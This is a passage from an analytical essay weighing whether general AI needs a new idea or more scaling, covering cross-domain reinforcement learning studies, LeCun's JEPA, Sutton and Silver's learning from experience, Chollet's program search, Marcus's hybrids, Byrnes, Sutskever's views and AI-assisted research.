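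One reply is that teaching a skill once and then making millions of copies is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a company. Another reply is that AI companies need only automate AI research, because the automated researchers can then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel notes that an automated researcher would not need to be taught PowerPoint, and he finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century.

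One reader answered that the systems wouldn't have to discover anything by themselves. If they did most of the coding and analysed experiments well, they might do 5 to 15 years of ordinary research in one to three. The reader also suggested that many agents could make up for slow learning by pooling experience. Even if they needed a thousand times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it quickly. The reader conceded that this would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

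Patel's dilemma is too strict. A company might build in Excel skills because customers will pay for them this year, even if it expects models to learn on the job in three years. Companies' purchases are good evidence about their next few products but weak evidence about anything later. Patel's description of the present is more convincing, and he has since explained it better. He now argues that models improve quickly only at tasks that are easy to repeat as well as easy to check. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem, but Amazon would block them if they kept placing the same order. Developers can build imitation websites, and models have become much better at using computers this year, but nobody can build an imitation election or start-up that behaves enough like a real one.

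He also grants that inefficiency may not matter much commercially, because a developer trains a model once and can use it in billions of sessions. Even extremely expensive training can therefore pay for itself where data is plentiful.

### Whether practice in one field helps in others

Companies would not need to build in every skill if training on some tasks made models better at others. Several groups have tested this by training a model with reinforcement learning in one field and then measuring its performance in others.

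In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models trained on mathematics improved steadily on mathematics problems outside the training set, from schoolwork to competition questions. They improved only slightly at programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) likewise found some transfer between mathematics and programming, but not much to less structured fields.

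*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers the explanation that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out what models already learned from their initial training text, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Its models improved in those fields even when trained on other things, whereas logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly with direct training. Even in mathematics and programming, training in other fields helped much more with easy tests than with hard ones. If the explanation is right, training on easily checked tasks will do least for the fields that the initial text barely covered, which are the ones where a general learner would be most useful.

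*Breaking Barriers* and the other studies measured what reinforcement learning adds, while *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared it with training a model to imitate worked solutions. After training on mathematics alone, models that learned by imitation lost more of their other skills than models that learned by reinforcement, but reinforcement learning brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

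*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that AI agents carried more of what they learned over to unfamiliar fields when their practice tasks gave them more information to sort through and required more planning. Having agents reason step by step during practice also preserved their performance in other fields. Training them to imitate examples beforehand reduced forgetting but made them worse in fields the examples didn't cover.

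These experiments are much smaller than the leading companies' training runs, and most train on one field at a time, while the companies train on thousands of varied tasks together. In the cross-domain study, training on all the fields together worked as well as or better than training on a single one, so single-field experiments may understate how much general skill broad enough practice can produce.

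## Is a new idea needed, or will more scale do?

No published method has beaten standard language models across a wide range of tasks with the same amount of computing. Several alternatives have done better on particular tasks, usually with small models. The standard approach has kept improving, partly because its developers adopted ideas that its critics favoured. Scaling and new ideas are therefore less opposed than the people arguing about them suggest.

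### Predicting meanings instead of pixels

Yann LeCun says language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions" (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). He thinks they lack a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that would let them make such predictions. He does not expect models that generate video to fix this, because they have to guess details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

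In 2022 he proposed an alternative called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a video into lists of numbers that represent its content. A second network, the predictor, sees the numbers for a video with patches missing and has to predict the numbers for the missing parts, not their pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system on more than a million hours of video by minimising

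$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the video with patches missing, $y$ is the whole video, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. An encoder could cheat by giving every video the same numbers, which would make the prediction perfect and useless. To prevent this, the researchers computed the target with $\bar{E}$, a copy of the encoder whose parameters slowly follow the original's.

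They then trained another predictor on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how the numbers would change after a given movement. To plan, the program receives a photograph of the goal. It predicts the results of 800 possible movements, keeps those that come closest to the goal, samples new ones near them, and does this ten times. The robot makes the best movement, and the program plans again.

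The team compared this system with Cosmos, a video generator, and Octo, a model that imitates robot demonstrations. These are the success rates in one laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% | 10% |

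V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) calls this a 15-fold advantage, but V-JEPA 2 also evaluated ten times as many candidate movements, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video, so more data does not explain V-JEPA 2's advantage.

The experiment was small, with ten trials for each task. The robot succeeded more often at placing a cup than at grasping one, although placing a cup requires grasping it, so either luck or the extra goal photographs in the placing task must have affected the results. The researchers had to find a suitable camera position by hand. They also adapted both rival systems themselves, and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

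In *VL-JEPA*, Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025) came closer to a comparison at equal compute. They trained one model to predict the words of a video's description and another to predict numbers representing the description's meaning. If asked what flipping a light switch will do, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right but share no words. A word predictor has to learn them as separate answers, while a good encoder gives them nearly the same numbers.

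Both models used the same vision network, data and number of training steps, but the meaning predictor had half as many trainable parameters. After 500,000 examples, they did about equally well. After 15 million, the meaning predictor scored 14.8 on a measure of caption quality, against 7.1 for the word predictor. It also had the right label among its top five guesses 41.0% of the time, against 27.2% for the word predictor.

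In models of up to a billion parameters, JEPA has beaten a standard model at describing and classifying videos with no more training than that model had. It is unclear whether the advantage would last, because the meaning predictor's caption score barely changed after the first five million training examples. Chen and colleagues also report that JEPA beat GPT-4o and other large models at recognising which action changed a scene, but those models were given only another model's written descriptions of the videos.

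LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted at the time that the company had no research results of its own, and it still had no product in early June. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July.

Recent results make his case harder to defend. GPT-6 Astra did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, so it must have been able to work out what its actions would do. The games are far simpler than a kitchen, but this result contradicts his claim as he words it. Generating every pixel has not failed either. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates images and video of three-dimensional scenes and, according to the company, keeps improving with more training compute. However, good pictures do not prove that a model can plan,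 and *From Generation to Simulation* cites evidence that a model's internal representation is more useful for choosing actions when the model learns to predict than when it learns to reconstruct.

JEPA may supplement language models rather than replace them. *ER-JEPA* (2026) builds on a method that trains a language model on both JEPA's objective and next-word prediction. Assran and colleagues connected their V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos.

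### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, think AI systems need to learn from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system trained on human text learns what people would say without testing whether it is true, so it can't get far beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn from measurable results over long periods. A health assistant, for instance, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

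The method is reinforcement learning. One central technique estimates the value of a situation, meaning the reward that is likely to follow from it, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $s'$ is the next one, $r$ is the reward received in between, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose A leads to B, B leads to the end with a reward of 1, both values start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first run, only B's value changes, to 0.5. On the second, A's value rises to 0.25 as soon as the agent reaches B, before any reward arrives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that Sutton and Andrew Barto described this method in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses it.

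DeepMind's Go programs give the best evidence for learning without human examples. For AlphaGo Zero, the researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also used far more compute, because it had to generate millions of games instead of studying a fixed collection. In mathematics, Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through practice.

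In both cases a computer could check the result, and the program could try again as many times as needed. Outside such fields, an untrained agent may never succeed. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, random guessing succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A pretrained model that gets each choice right 90% of the time succeeds in $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successful attempts to learn from.

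This is roughly what AI companies now do. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained language model and applied reinforcement learning without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Sutton and Silver were right that learning from results would matter. But the largest gains have come from adding it to a model trained on human text, which Sutton considers the wrong foundation. No agent that learned from experience alone has matched language models across general tasks.

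### Searching for programs

François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. He thinks deep learning is good at intuition but poor at exact, step-by-step reasoning, and he would have a machine write a small program for each new problem. On an ARC puzzle, for example, it would look for a program that turns every example input grid into its output grid, then run that program on the test grid.

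Searching for the right program is hard because there are so many possible ones. With 100 basic operations, there are $100^5$, or ten billion, programs of five steps. Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search. If it could narrow each step to five plausible operations, only $5^5$, or 3,125, programs would remain.

Language models have solved more puzzles with this kind of search than on their own. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He solved about half of a public set of puzzles, while GPT-4o answering directly solved fewer than 10%. In September 2025 Jeremy Berman had xAI's Grok 4 write and revise candidate rules for the harder ARC-AGI-2 and scored 29.4%, compared with about 16% for Grok 4 alone.

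Neither result compared methods at equal compute, since thousands of attempts use much more compute than one. Berman got his result by replacing Python programs with plain English instructions, which suggests that the search helped more than the formal language did. Ordinary reasoning models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 with no separate search program.

Chollet attributed the first big jump, by OpenAI's o3, to what appeared to be a search through possible chains of reasoning, which he regards as programs written in words. He may be right, though OpenAI has not published enough detail to tell. But if reinforcement learning can teach a language model to search, researchers don't have to build the search themselves, and his proposal then describes what scaling produced.

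### Networks joined to rules

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack variables, symbols that can stand for anything. In one of his early experiments, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it tended to answer 1110. A person quickly sees the rule "output equals input" and applies it to any number, but the network had learned each digit separately, and none of its training examples ended in 1.

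AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, is the clearest success for the hybrid of networks and rules that he proposes. A rule-based program deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. When it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. On 30 olympiad problems, the full system solved 25, the rule-based part alone solved 14, and GPT-4 solved none.

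AlphaGeometry's language model had about 150 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. AlphaGeometry is probably the strongest case of a hybrid beating a standard model with far less training, although it only solves geometry problems. In 2025 a general language model reached gold-medal standard on the whole International Mathematical Olympiad without a rule-based system.

Today's agents rely on programs and formal proofs, which supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful. It gives little support to the stronger claim that people must design symbols into the system, because a language model can use a calculator or write a program without a person specifying when. His copying example is also somewhat less convincing now, since a transformer reuses the same parameters at every position and can copy a symbol from almost anywhere in its prompt.

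### An undiscovered algorithm in the brain

Steven Byrnes set out the most radical version of the view that a new idea is needed in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He thinks the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, and that it would work far better than today's methods on modest hardware. He points out that people invented language, science and technology with no earlier civilisation to imitate, whereas language models are trained on what people have already written.

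Some biological evidence supports a general algorithm. The cortex has a broadly similar layered structure throughout. In experiments published in 2000, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from their eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed cells that responded to the angles of lines, as cells in the visual cortex do, though in a less orderly arrangement. The same tissue can evidently learn different things. But regions of the cortex differ in their cells and connections, so one algorithm may not explain all of it.

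Byrnes has no working system to compare with a language model. He expects such a system to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes people, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against his view, but it also leaves outsiders with nothing to test.

Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without finding this algorithm, but researchers have only recently been able to afford suitable experiments. The past failure is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that nobody will find it in the next ten years. Carlsmith's middle estimate implies $10^{24}$ FLOP for thirty years of brain activity, which a B200 at half its peak speed would take about 280,000 hours to do. At $4 per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.1 million. Many more groups can afford that than could have afforded Byrnes's $10 million in 2019.

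Deep learning also has the simplicity that appeals to Byrnes in the brain. Programmers can write the core of a transformer and its training procedure in a few hundred lines of code. A trained model's complexity comes from what it learned. Deep learning might therefore already be the simple algorithm, or a crude version of it.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling as a co-author of AlexNet and later as OpenAI's chief scientist. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers," and doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

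He thinks models lack people's ability to generalise. He likens them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student also does very well after only 100 hours of practice, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. He also suspects that companies choose reinforcement-learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score highly but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

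Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, because their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for this explanation, so people's ability to learn them must come from a better general method of learning. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, since programming may draw on much older abilities, such as planning and language. He concedes that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case people's advantage might come partly from hardware.

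He mentions better value functions, which estimate how well things are going before the final result, as one possible improvement. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. But he thinks value functions only make learning faster. When Patel asked him about the more fundamental principle, he said he had opinions he could not discuss. Without a published method, nobody can compare his idea with a standard model at any scale.

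Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals spend. He argues that this is enough to find an idea, because the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips each. Patel replied that people were convinced by the transformer only as they tested it with more and more compute, and asked how Sutskever would recognise the next such idea among 50 candidates. This is a real difficulty, because the transformer's advantage over older networks grows so much with scale.

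Sutskever clarified his position two days after an article presented the interview as the end of scaling. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements without stalling, but thinks "something important" will still be missing.

### The record of scaling

Forecasts that scaling was about to stop working have a poor record. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. In February 2025, he again saw signs of a wall and told readers to expect a major correction in the industry, "possibly soon" (Marcus, 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before December 2024 and by almost 25 in the 21 months after. In early 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and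 concluded that AI had come this far without a change of paradigm.

Sam Altman made the same case more bluntly in a talk at Stanford. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided". He argued that a model that had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture was clearly producing new knowledge. But he admitted that language models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement.

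Whether Marcus was wrong depends partly on what "scaling" means. He was writing about *pure* scaling, in which a developer trains the same kind of model on more data with more chips. The gains from that did shrink. Dubach writes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that OpenAI's model Orion reached GPT-4's level after a fifth of its training and improved little during the rest, so the company released it as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5. Developers then put more computing into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. People disagree about whether that counts as scaling or as a new idea, as they do in the dispute over Cotra's forecast.

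By the Rosetta Stone study's rough estimate, using a hundred times the training compute with unchanged methods would add a little over two thirds of the difference in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that increase in compute would take almost three years, while the actual step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months. Scale alone would therefore have kept AI improving, but noticeably more slowly than it did.

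The failed forecasts show that critics have underestimated the existing approach, including how readily developers can modify it. That doesn't prove the approach will reach general intelligence, because systems can keep improving for years and still lack something such as lasting learning.

### Who has conceded what

Marcus has collected remarks by industry leaders that he reads as admissions that scaling has failed. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he relies on Altman's statement "I bet there is another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as the transformer was over the LSTM. Altman predicts that a better design exists, but he does not say that AGI depends on it. The word "need" in the headline is Marcus's. The Stanford talk makes it hard to believe that Altman has lost faith in scaling.

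Marcus also quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said in late 2024 that scaling laws were not physical laws and that some scepticism was healthy. Nadella was describing a debate, and by Marcus's account he then recommended scaling computing time during reasoning next. Elon Musk was talking about a company rather than a method when he said that xAI was "not built right".

Marcus has a stronger case with LeCun, who rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence but grants that they are good at writing code, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. But LeCun has argued this for years, so he is hardly a convert. Sutskever thinks something is missing but expects scaling to keep working. Demis Hassabis, also on Marcus's list, said in December 2025 that companies should push scaling as far as possible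 because it would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He suspected that one or two further breakthroughs would be needed.

### Current models with a few additions

Hassabis takes a middle view and thinks general intelligence will come from today's models plus a few new parts. The likely candidates are lasting memory, better learning from experience, and a world model for physical tasks.

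Recent history supports this view better than either extreme. Developers kept the pretrained language model and added reinforcement learning, then tools, then methods for managing long records of the model's work. The network itself is also changing gradually. In a transformer, attention is the step in which each word draws on every earlier one, and the computation it requires quadruples when the text doubles in length. According to Dubach, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a method that needs less computation in three of every four layers and keeps full attention in the fourth.

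Dubach goes further and claims that mathematicians have proved a ceiling for the transformer, but the results he lists don't show this. One concerns the amount of computation attention requires, which more hardware can supply. Another says that no computable model can answer every possible question correctly, which is also true of any computer program that might replace the transformer. A third, GPT-4's 59% score on three-digit multiplication, is a measurement of an old model, not a theorem.

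The middle view also has a weakness, since almost any outcome would fit it. If a company replaced next-word prediction with a new way of learning but kept a transformer somewhere in the system, supporters could still call the change an addition. They could make a stricter claim, that most of the final system's training compute will go into predicting existing data. Even that may already be false, because Sutskever has heard that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, although his source was posts on Twitter.

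Some of the proposed additions may also be hard to make. Lasting learning from small amounts of experience conflicts with how current networks store knowledge, because new training tends to overwrite old skills. If a solution requires a different kind of memory throughout the network, it will look more like the new idea critics have been asking for.

### Letting AI look for the idea

A missing idea might not delay general intelligence much if AI systems can find it. In his remark about a new architecture, Altman also suggested that AI could help find one, and Dubach believes people will not design the transformer's successor without AI's help.

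The early results are improvements to existing systems. Google's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to programs and a computer tests them, found a way to speed up part of Gemini's software, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a 630-line script that lets an agent edit training code, run a five-minute experiment and keep whatever helps. On code he had already tuned carefully, it found about 20 improvements that together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%.

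In a more ambitious experiment, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues (2025) had a computer search for a learning rule. The computer adjusted the rule by which a population of agents learned, and kept the changes that made the agents learn better. The resulting rule outperformed all the rules people had designed on a standard set of Atari games, and it also did well in environments not used in the search. This is closer to finding a new idea, but the researchers had specified the form the rule could take.

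Agents have so far done poorly at open-ended research, as shown when they tried to answer the questions of two unpublished papers. They might do better at looking for a learning algorithm, because researchers can easily check the result by training a network with it and measuring how much data it needs. The advantage of an idea like the transformer shows up at around $10^{19}$ FLOP, which a B200 performs in about 80 minutes at peak speed. Testing 10,000 ideas at that size would take $10^{23}$ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The large companies could easily run that many tests, so the harder problems are thinking of ideas worth testing and recognising any whose advantage appears only at a much larger scale.
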